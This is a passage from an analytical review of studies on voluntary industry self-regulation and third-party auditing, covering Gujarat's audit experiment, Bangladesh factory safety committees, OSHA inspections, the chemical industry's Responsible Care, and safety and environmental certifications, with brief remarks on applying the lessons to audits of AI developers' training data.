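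The worst plants might refuse to join a voluntary program. Even when the law required audits, roughly 30 percent of plants submitted none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system. A plant that did join a voluntary program might leave once it was assigned an auditor it couldn't influence.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that recheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment of auditors and rechecks of their work in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

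Annual random assignment of auditors would be harder to use with AI developers. An auditor can get to know a textile plant in a day, but understanding how a developer collects and filters its training data could take months, and changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when clients are complicated, as in financial auditing, where auditors must first learn a company's books. They also think reputation may keep auditors more honest in a market with only a few large audit firms, but add that recent American experience with such markets is not reassuring.

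Rechecks should carry over more easily to audits of training data. A second team could draw its own random sample of the documents that passed a developer's filter and compare the error rate it finds with the first auditor's. The developer would have to keep the dataset unchanged between the two audits.

### When buyers do the enforcing

An experiment in Bangladesh comes closer to a voluntary program, because companies rather than a government did the enforcing. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, that would meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. The government enforced this law weakly. A group of 29 mostly North American retailers and clothing companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh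 Worker Safety and promised to enforce the law on their suppliers. (Many European buyers joined a separate agreement with labor unions, the Accord.)

Buyers joined the Alliance voluntarily, but factories had much less choice about taking part in its programs. A factory that refused lost the business of all 29 members, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* tested the committee program at 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance was introducing its programs in stages anyway, so Boudreau could pick 41 factories by lottery to go first while the other 43 waited. Factories in the program got two days of training for four committee members and had to write an action plan. For the next six months, they had to send the Alliance evidence of each required activity within a few days, and the Alliance followed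 up with calls and visits.

Before the program, all but one of the factories had a committee on paper, but only 15 percent of the committees had ever assessed risks. About five months later, 56 percent of committees in the program had done so, compared with still 15 percent in the waiting factories. The program raised factories' scores by 0.22 standard deviations on an index of compliance with the committee law, and by 0.16 on an index of physical safety and safety awareness. For example, workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. Boudreau found no sign that the program reduced wages, employment or productivity.

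These gains are small, and the committees had no detectable effect on the most expensive work, repairing unsafe buildings. Deaths were too rare to study.

Officially recorded injuries rose slightly in the program factories, though this could be chance, while visits to factory clinics fell by about 16 percent. Boudreau attributes this to workers getting hurt less but reporting more of their minor injuries. A program that improves reporting can therefore look harmful if evaluators use only injury records.

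Most of the improvement was at the better-managed factories, which Boudreau identified by how often managers met with workers to discuss production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by only 0.08 in the other half. Safety rose by 0.23 and 0.06, respectively, but with so few factories that difference could be chance. In the poorly managed half, job satisfaction and mental well-being also got worse for a time. Both groups faced the same threat of losing customers, but they differed in ways other than management, so management may not fully explain the results. The results still fit Potoski and Prakash's point that some firms break rules because they lack the skill to follow them.

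Boudreau's team returned again three or four months after the close monitoring had ended. The improvement in compliance had fully lasted. The safety gain had shrunk to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps partly because the waiting factories were also improving. The compliance result is encouraging, but it covers only a few months, and the factories were still under the Alliance's general monitoring and still wanted its members' orders.

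The team also found errors in the Alliance's own records. Of the 36 factories that had started the program by the second visit, 13 had committees that had not assessed risks, yet the Alliance had recorded an assessment at all 13. A couple of factories had falsified the paperwork, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had a strong sanction and monitored these factories intensively, but it relied heavily on documents that the factories sent in, and it took visits by outsiders to find the errors.

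### Random inspections as a yardstick

Government inspections give a rough idea of what legal force can achieve. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent (with a margin of error from about 2 to 18 percent) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

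The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because employers' own injury logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs, which raises the number of recorded injuries.

The agency randomly chose which firms to inspect, but the study was not quite a true experiment because the researchers didn't have the list the agency had chosen from. Instead, they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. A US Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence "moderate" for that reason, but noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

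The same three researchers later studied a lottery that OSHA, the federal safety agency, used to choose which of 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries, over about four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference that large would still turn up about 7 percent of the time. The summary calls the estimate conservative because OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so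 even the lower estimate looks like good value.

Comparing these figures with the 20 percent reduction that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for the voluntary OHSAS 18001 standard doesn't show that voluntary programs work better. Certified workplaces had chosen to reorganize how they managed safety, whereas an inspection is a single visit that the employer didn't ask for. The uninspected workplaces were also under the same law, and an inspector could have visited any of them. The inspection studies therefore measure the effect of one more inspection and leave out whatever the law and the threat of inspection were already achieving everywhere. Levine acknowledges this limit.

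More inspections don't always help much. During the audit experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also doubled the inspection rate at some Gujarat plants, choosing the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to pollute most up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues likewise calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

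Random selection still makes sense for rechecking auditors, because an auditor who could predict the rechecks would know which readings were safe to invent. Inspectors with limited time do more good where they expect the worst problems, but they need decent information to know where to look. The Gujarat regulator had poor information, which truthful audits would have improved.

Voluntary safety programs have rarely been tested this rigorously. OSHA runs one, the Voluntary Protection Programs, and reports that members have far fewer injuries than other workplaces in their industries. But a workplace can join and stay only if its injury rate is below the industry average. Levine gave Congress an example of why this comparison is misleading. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the program's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms will have had fewer injuries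 by luck, and only those can join. The members will have low injury rates and a record of improvement that the program did not cause. To avoid this error, an evaluator would have to follow all 100 firms, including those that failed to qualify.

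## Responsible Care in the US chemical industry, 1989 to 2010

Responsible Care is the safety and environmental code of the US chemical industry's main trade association. Researchers have followed both member and non-member firms for about twenty years. Since 1987 the EPA has collected yearly figures on toxic releases from every sizable chemical plant, member or not, and employers must report serious accidents to OSHA. With these records, economists could test whether the code made members cleaner or safer, and later whether outside auditors improved it.

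### A code with a "velvet glove"

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident also hurt other chemical companies. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe insurers who became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals, and quote a Dow Chemical vice president who realized that even a company with the best record in the world would suffer from another company's accident. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

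The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member company had to adopt it. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing neighbors for an emergency. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

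Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association did not require an outside check of these reports. A board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the first decade. It offered help to companies that seemed to be falling behind.

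Campaigners found that members often didn't keep even the easy promises. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review in which people from other chemical companies looked at a member's procedures but did not look for violations. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

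### Members' pollution

King and Lenox ran the first large statistical test, using data from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and treated a plant that emitted more than predicted as a poor performer.

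Companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. This is consistent with adverse selection, though companies with bad records may also have joined because they wanted help.

King and Lenox then tested whether members improved faster than non-members after 1990. In one model, which controlled for size, past emissions and a few other characteristics, members improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. Another model compared each company with itself in the years when it was and wasn't a member, which removes any permanent difference between companies. In that model, the effect of membership was not statistically significant.

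The second result is weaker evidence than it may seem. In such a model, only companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 provide information about membership, and there weren't many of them (membership grew from 130 firms to 160). In the company-level data, the estimated slowdown was larger than in the first model, but much less certain.

The program looked worse in a before-and-after comparison. Non-members' toxic emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than in the three years before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. The gap remained statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies.

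The program may still have done some good. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the program caused some of the non-members' improvement, and comparing members with non-members understates its effect.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize the data behind these results. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a ratio that each plant reported for its change in output. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

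They also dealt with selection differently, using instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to join a program but has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow now has to do some of the work Responsible Care calls for anyway, so joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier when their sister plants face such pressure, membership is the likely reason.

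Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of the companies under such pressure join, compared with 30 percent of other companies, and that their remaining plants pollute 3 percent more. The pressure brought in an extra 20 percent of companies, so membership must have raised pollution by 3/0.2 = 15 percent at those extra companies' plants. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any error by five. If Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey and use it to cut pollution in Louisiana, the reduction has nothing to do with Responsible Care, but the method counts five times that reduction as an effect of the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested the instrument and found no problem, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

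Their final estimate, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain, but neither the study nor an earlier version of it found a worthwhile reduction in pollution. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, estimated that the average effect on air pollution per employee was between a 2 percent fall and a 12 percent rise.

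In the earlier version, members appeared to pollute about 20 percent more per employee than similar non-members before the correction for selection. Afterward the difference was 3 to 5 percent, which could be due to chance. Most of the original gap probably existed because companies that found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think some of these companies used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

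In Dawson and Segerson's theory, a voluntary program can succeed even if only a few members reduce their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such members in Responsible Care and found that membership clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of member plants. Large plants responded no better than small ones, but plants that had polluted heavily in the past responded somewhat better than cleaner ones.

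### Members' accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favorable conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. They found 304 of these at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members had more accidents per plant than non-members, but their plants also differed in size and in the hazards of their work. The estimated effect of the program depends heavily on how one corrects for this:

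| Method | Accidents per 100 member plants per year | Comparison rate | Apparent effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with non-members | 1.59 | 1.12 | +0.47 |
| Matching | 1.59 | about 2.25 | −0.66 |
| Instrumental variable | 1.32 (modeled) | 4.31 | −2.99 |

(The 2.25 is the actual rate at member plants plus the 0.66 accidents that the matching method credits the program with preventing.)

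Matching, the method behind the OHSAS 18001 estimate, compares member plants with non-member plants that looked about equally likely to belong. This corrects for recorded differences between plants, such as the number of employees or past OSHA inspections, but not for hazards that appear in no database, such as a dangerous chemical reaction or an old pressure vessel.

The instrumental variable method is meant to deal with these hidden dangers too. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law required companies to control with the best available equipment. A company with a high share had to cut its pollution whether or not it joined Responsible Care, so it might as well join and get the publicity. The equipment itself should have little effect on accidents, because burning off fumes before they leave a chimney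 does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding.

The model's results suggested that companies joining for unrecorded reasons also tended to have more dangerous plants. Member plants would therefore have had an estimated 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the program, almost four times the rate at non-members. With the program, the rate was 69.3 percent lower. The matching estimate of the reduction was about 29 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the accident rate members would have had without Responsible Care, which nobody could observe.

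The larger number may be unreliable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied a narrower group of accidents, those involving process failures such as leaks and explosions or violations of rules related to the program's codes. The model estimated that without the program, members would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. The total includes the narrower group, so at least one of the estimates must be badly off.

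The instrument may also be weak. Li and colleagues found that the share of hazardous air pollutants did not help predict which companies belonged in a later period, from 1995 to 2010. Even in the original study, the larger estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard.

The matching estimate is safer to use, though it would be too low if members had more hidden dangers. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a figure of $26 million in property damage per accident. At that rate, even a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants would save about $180 million a year, which is a lot for a program with no fines or inspectors. They attribute the reduction to the attention of senior managers. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports, plants had to audit themselves, and executives of leading companies pressed lagging ones at quarterly regional meetings.

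The improvement may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to accidents from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. They suggest that the benefit went mainly to early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents brings a company large benefits at low cost, while cutting many toxic emissions brings small benefits at high cost. A safer plant pays less for insurance and liability. Better management can improve safety a lot without much new equipment, and workers have strong reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or installing expensive controls, and a company may get nothing back, especially if the law doesn't restrict the chemical. In the model of a company's choice between working and shirking,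 accident prevention has a high private benefit (v) and a low cost (c), so a company might do it without the threat of a penalty.

Barnett and King's data on share prices show that shareholders had something to lose from accidents. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal. The responsible company's shares lost an average of 1 percent of their expected value within five days. If an employee died, they lost another 2.6 percent. The losses were proportionally much smaller at large companies.

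If private cost explains the results, the program should have worked best against fatal accidents, which cost a company the most. It is hard to tell whether it did, because the data include only about 100 fatal accidents. In the instrumental variable model, the estimated reduction in fatal accidents is about 55 percent, less than for accidents as a whole, and this could be chance.

The accident rate may instead have fallen because companies pressed each other on safety to protect a shared reputation, in which case private benefit mattered less. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company also lowered the share prices of others, which gave competitors good reason to apply this pressure. Competitors probably cared less about routine emissions, which rarely make the news.

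Differences in reporting could also explain part of the contrast. Companies report their own toxic emissions, which are easier to overlook than deaths and hospitalizations. King and Lenox suggest that members might have reported them more cautiously or accurately than non-members. If joining made a company count its emissions more carefully, its reported pollution would rise even if its actual pollution didn't.

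The two results also come from different instruments and models, and some of the difference between them may be statistical error. The explanation from costs and benefits still seems the most likely to me because it fits what companies were asked to do, though neither study tests it directly.

### The auditors arrive

By 2002 the program was losing support. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. Once companies had adopted the codes, the program gave them little more to do, and some began to distance themselves from it.

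That June the association approved a requirement that every member obtain third-party certification. It took effect in 2005, and companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits at headquarters and a sample of plants. They had to renew certification every three years. They could use either the association's own management standard or a version that combined Responsible Care with ISO 14001.

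Adding auditors looked like the remedy critics had been asking for. Because the same companies were in the program before and after the auditors came, economists could also test the effect of the audits by comparing the change at member plants with the change at non-member plants over the same years.

In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. The result held under several different models.

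The 2013 draft covered more plants, and its results were more encouraging when measured in pounds. It found that after certification, members cut their emissions by about 49,000 pounds more per plant than non-members did. But members had much higher emissions to begin with, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds. For example, a 10 percent cut removes 15,000 pounds at a plant that emits 150,000 pounds, but only 6,000 at a plant that emits 60,000. In percentage terms, the draft found no significant average difference between members' and non-members' cuts.

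*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied safety at 1,136 facilities over the same period and also found no statistically significant effect.

The accident result is very uncertain because serious accidents are rare. In their 2014 draft, which covered 1,460 facilities, Li and colleagues counted only 150 accidents in 16 years. Members had 32 in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after it began. The draft's main estimate was that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.44 to a rise of about 0.62. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so certification could have halved their accident rate without the analysis detecting it. The final study used fewer facilities, so it was probably not much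 more precise.

### Why certification may have changed so little

The most likely reason is that the auditors, like ISO 14001 auditors, confirmed that a member had a management system, not that it polluted less. A plant that polluted heavily could therefore pass if it documented its goals well.

Auditors in the Gujarat experiment measured the pollution itself. Under Responsible Care, a company could satisfy the auditors with good procedures and still avoid costly pollution controls.

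Certification may also have added little because regulation had grown. If the law already covered three-quarters of the program's requirements, an honest auditor would mostly have confirmed that members were obeying the law. Non-members had to obey it too, so the two groups would look alike even if members took certification seriously.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the accident result. They suggest that safety measures are in a company's own interest, so plants were already following them and auditors had little to correct. This fits the argument about private benefit. In 2014 they also suggested that certification works where a program has been failing, as it had with pollution, based on the draft finding that certified plants had cut more pounds of emissions. The 2019 study no longer supported this, because it found that auditors made no discernible difference even though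 members had plenty of pollution left to cut.

The timing of the change may have led the studies to underestimate its benefit. Members learned in 2002 that auditors were coming, and a company that fixed its problems in 2003 or 2004 would have improved before the studies' start date for certification. Others did not complete their first audit until 2007. Averages can also conceal improvement at some plants if others got worse.

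The role of sanctions is less clear. Vidovic and colleagues note that critics had doubted the threat of expulsion, partly because membership was voluntary. According to Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, the association did design a system to discipline and help companies that failed to comply. But none of these studies measures how often companies faced consequences for a bad audit.

### More favorable findings

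King became more optimistic about Responsible Care. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's research but then responded constructively, with new leadership for the program and outside verification. He cites a 2005 study he published with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

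This is encouraging, but it can't show that certification worked. The study came out the year certification became mandatory, before most companies could have shown results from it. Companies that set up a good management system may also have been planning to cut their waste anyway.

King also cites evidence that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others more after Bhopal than before it. This damage shrank once Responsible Care began, particularly when the company that had the accident was a member.

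Investors may have thought that members were becoming safer. But Barnett and King also describe ways a trade association can limit the damage accidents do to its industry without preventing any. It can lobby against new rules, coordinate what companies tell the public, and arrange plant tours so that neighbors are less alarmed when something goes wrong. The chemical association arranged thousands of plant tours and spent millions of dollars on advertising. Responsible Care was meant to improve both safety and the industry's image, and the evidence that it improved the image is more consistent than the evidence that it improved safety.

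The program still exists, and its recent safety figures look good. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004. It also reports that, since 2017, members have reduced employee injuries and illnesses by 26 percent and the most serious class of process safety events by 24 percent. Contractor injuries fell by only 11 percent.

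These figures compare members only with their own record in 2017. In *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), the association also says that members are three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. But it doesn't adjust for the kinds of companies that join or the work they do, so the comparison doesn't separate the program's effect from differences in who joins.

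The environmental figures are weaker. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. Greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14 percent and sulfur oxide intensity by 39 percent, but intensity measures emissions relative to output, so a company can reduce it and still emit more in total if it produces more.

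Some of the safety gains have also reversed. In June 2025 the association announced in *Responsible Care Companies Achieve Trifecta of Record Safety Performance* (2025) that accidents during chemical distribution were at a record low, 35 percent below the 2017 level. A year later it reported a 26 percent reduction. If both figures use the same baseline, these accidents rose by about 14 percent between the two reports.

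To judge the recent record properly, an evaluator would need comparable figures for non-members and reliable records of when each company was a member. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the association which companies had been members between 2002 and 2004, just before certification began, but it refused to tell them. They had to assume that any company listed as a member in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout.

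## Statistical studies of other certification and pledge programs

Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but it did not cut pollution, and researchers could detect no effect from compulsory certification. The reasons could be peculiar to American chemical companies, but researchers have used similar methods to study safety certificates, environmental standards, a government pledge and privacy seals on websites. Safety certification should prevent injuries if private benefit matters as much as the chemical industry's record suggests, because injuries cost employers money.

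### Safety certificates in three countries

OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999, requires a workplace to have certain safety procedures but doesn't require a low injury rate.

Viswanathan and colleagues conducted an American study covering 1995 to 2016, using injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to BSI, the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces. It found that safer workplaces sought certification and then cut injuries and illnesses by a further 20 percent. The researchers also estimated a 24 percent fall in cases serious enough that the employer had to restrict a worker's duties or move the worker to another job.

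Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about Spain. They used a government survey of managers at 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate. The managers reported their firms' accidents over the previous two years:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
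| Minor, all sectors | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all sectors | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal, all sectors | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Minor, construction only | 105 | 186 |
| Serious, construction only | 0.64 | 5.33 |

(A "minor" accident is one that led to time off work but was neither serious nor fatal.)

Across all sectors, the differences in minor and serious accidents could be due to chance. Certified firms had a higher death rate, and the difference was statistically significant, but it is sensitive to single deaths at small firms because the figures average each firm's own rate. One death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000, which would raise the average for all 1,898 certified firms by about 0.05, as much as the entire average for uncertified firms.

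The Spanish and American results are easier to reconcile than they appear, because dangerous industries in Spain were more likely to seek certification. In construction, where minor accidents were most common, 45 percent of the firms surveyed had the certificate, compared with 29 percent in public administration and education, where they were least common. An overall comparison of certified and uncertified firms therefore makes the certificate look worse than it should, because it compares many builders with many offices and schools.

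Certified construction firms had far fewer accidents than uncertified ones. Certified firms also had far fewer minor accidents in the chemical industry and in a mixed group of other industries. So firms in dangerous industries may seek certification more often, while within some of those industries the safer firms get it. Viswanathan and colleagues compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, so they would have seen only the pattern within industries.

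This explanation has limits. In the other nine sectors, certified firms did not have clearly fewer accidents. Certified firms were also larger, and larger firms in the survey had fewer minor accidents per employee. When Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues accounted for sector and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5 percent of the variation between firms. The survey was also done at only one point in time, so it can't show whether any firm became safer after it was certified.

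A Danish study is harder to reconcile with the American one, because it did follow workplaces over time. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14 percent lower two years before certification, and it was almost the same, 15 percent lower, three years after. If certification had cut severe accidents by another 20 percent, the gap would have grown to about 31 percent, which is outside the study's margin of error (3 to 25 percent). Reportable accidents overall did not fall either.

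One possible explanation is timing. Suppose a factory has 10 injuries a year until it decides to get certified. It spends the next two years repairing machines and training supervisors, which reduces injuries to 8 a year, and they stay at 8 after the audit. Comparing the years after certification with the last year before it would show no effect, but comparing them with the years before the preparation began would show a 20 percent reduction. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that the Danish workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification, though they may equally have been safer all along.

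Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think many firms adopt the standard for appearances. They cite a survey of 136 businesses in five European countries, where improving the corporate image was one of the top reasons for getting a certified safety system. That motive doesn't rule out real improvement, but it gives firms more reason to complete the paperwork than to make repairs. The American estimate of 20 percent is probably best treated as the high end of this kind of certificate's effect.

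### An environmental standard with a "weak sword"

If voluntary programs work because they benefit the companies that join, ISO 14001 should do worse than workplace safety programs, because pollution costs a factory much less than injuries do. The political scientists who developed the club theory of voluntary programs also call ISO 14001's monitoring and sanctions a "weak sword."

In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash nevertheless found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The study covered more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. In a companion study (2005) of nearly 3,700 facilities, they estimated that certification also improved facilities' compliance with the law, even after allowing for past compliance.

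Responsible Care's auditors also checked management systems, but made no detectable difference to emissions. One reason for the contrast may be that some customers insisted on ISO 14001. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how Ford and General Motors announced in September 1999 that all their direct suppliers would have to be certified. The chemical industry's association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford was skeptical and wanted an independent auditor. A supplier that might lose Ford's business has more reason to keep its certificate than a chemical company had to remain in good standing with Responsible Care.

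Pressure from customers may also lead suppliers to comply only on paper. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001 and similar standards which found that the benefits depend on whether managers use the system in their daily decisions. A supplier that only wants the contract can write the manual and pass the audit without changing how it operates.

Other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results, so the two favorable ones aren't conclusive. Controlling for a plant's past record also can't account for its plans, such as cleaner equipment it had already decided to install.

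### How much did the 33/50 pledge achieve?

Companies that joined the EPA's 33/50 program pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The program had no auditor and no penalty for failure, although a separate law required companies to report their releases publicly. Estimates of how much the program itself reduced releases range from zero to about 28 percent.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Consider a hypothetical company that releases 100 tons in 1988 and cuts 8 tons every year, so that it releases 76 tons when the program starts in 1991 and 44 tons in 1995. This 56 percent cut from 1988 more than keeps the company's promise, but a comparison with its earlier trend shows no effect from the program, because the company was already cutting 8 tons a year before it joined.

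Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that participants' releases had continued a decline that began before the program. The earlier trend is a fair baseline only if it would have continued at the same rate without the program. The first cuts are usually the cheapest, so the decline might otherwise have slowed, in which case this method underestimates the program's effect.

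Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and other laws required companies to phase them out whether or not they joined the program. Counting those two would credit the program with reductions that the law required. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, left them out and found no reduction due to the program in several major industries, including the chemical industry.

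Innes and Sam (2008) found more positive results in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. Joining was followed by lower pollution and fewer inspections, and the hope of fewer inspections was one reason companies joined. The program's official description doesn't mention this reward. Regulators may find such rewards hard to offer openly. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA takes a political risk whenever it rewards businesses it is supposed to police, so it offers little and few businesses join.

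Because companies faced a threat of regulation, whether 33/50 deserves credit for their pollution cuts is partly a question of definition. The companies with the most to fear from regulators had the strongest reasons to join, and the same fear gave them reasons to cut pollution anyway. The program deserves some credit if companies used it to respond to the threat, but if they would have responded the same way without it, the threat was the cause of the cuts.

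### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) separated two kinds of legal pressure that studies of 33/50 tend to combine. It examined American facilities under the Clean Air Act that had committed to police themselves. Under an EPA policy, companies can get lower penalties if they find, report and fix their own violations.

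Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records.

The result on threats seems to conflict with Dawson and Segerson's theory, in which the threat of a tax sustains a voluntary agreement. But that tax would apply to the whole industry if pollution stayed too high, whereas a company facing a specific penalty today can relieve the pressure just by signing a commitment. After that, it matters whether anyone checks on the company. Short and Toffel's result may also reflect a selection effect, because companies that volunteer without being threatened probably care more about compliance to begin with.

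The finding about poor compliers is discouraging for anyone who hopes self-policing will reform an industry's worst members. It also fits the factory experiment in Bangladesh, where the better-managed factories made most of the progress.

### Trade associations that expel members

Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than expected for their size, and its association expelled no members in the program's first decade. To test whether these facts were connected, Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programs, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history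 of expelling members that broke the rules.

Expulsion could improve the membership by discouraging firms that expect to be thrown out from joining and by attracting clean firms that don't want to be associated with laggards. Lenox suggests that some small, clean companies stayed out of Responsible Care because membership might have hurt their reputations.

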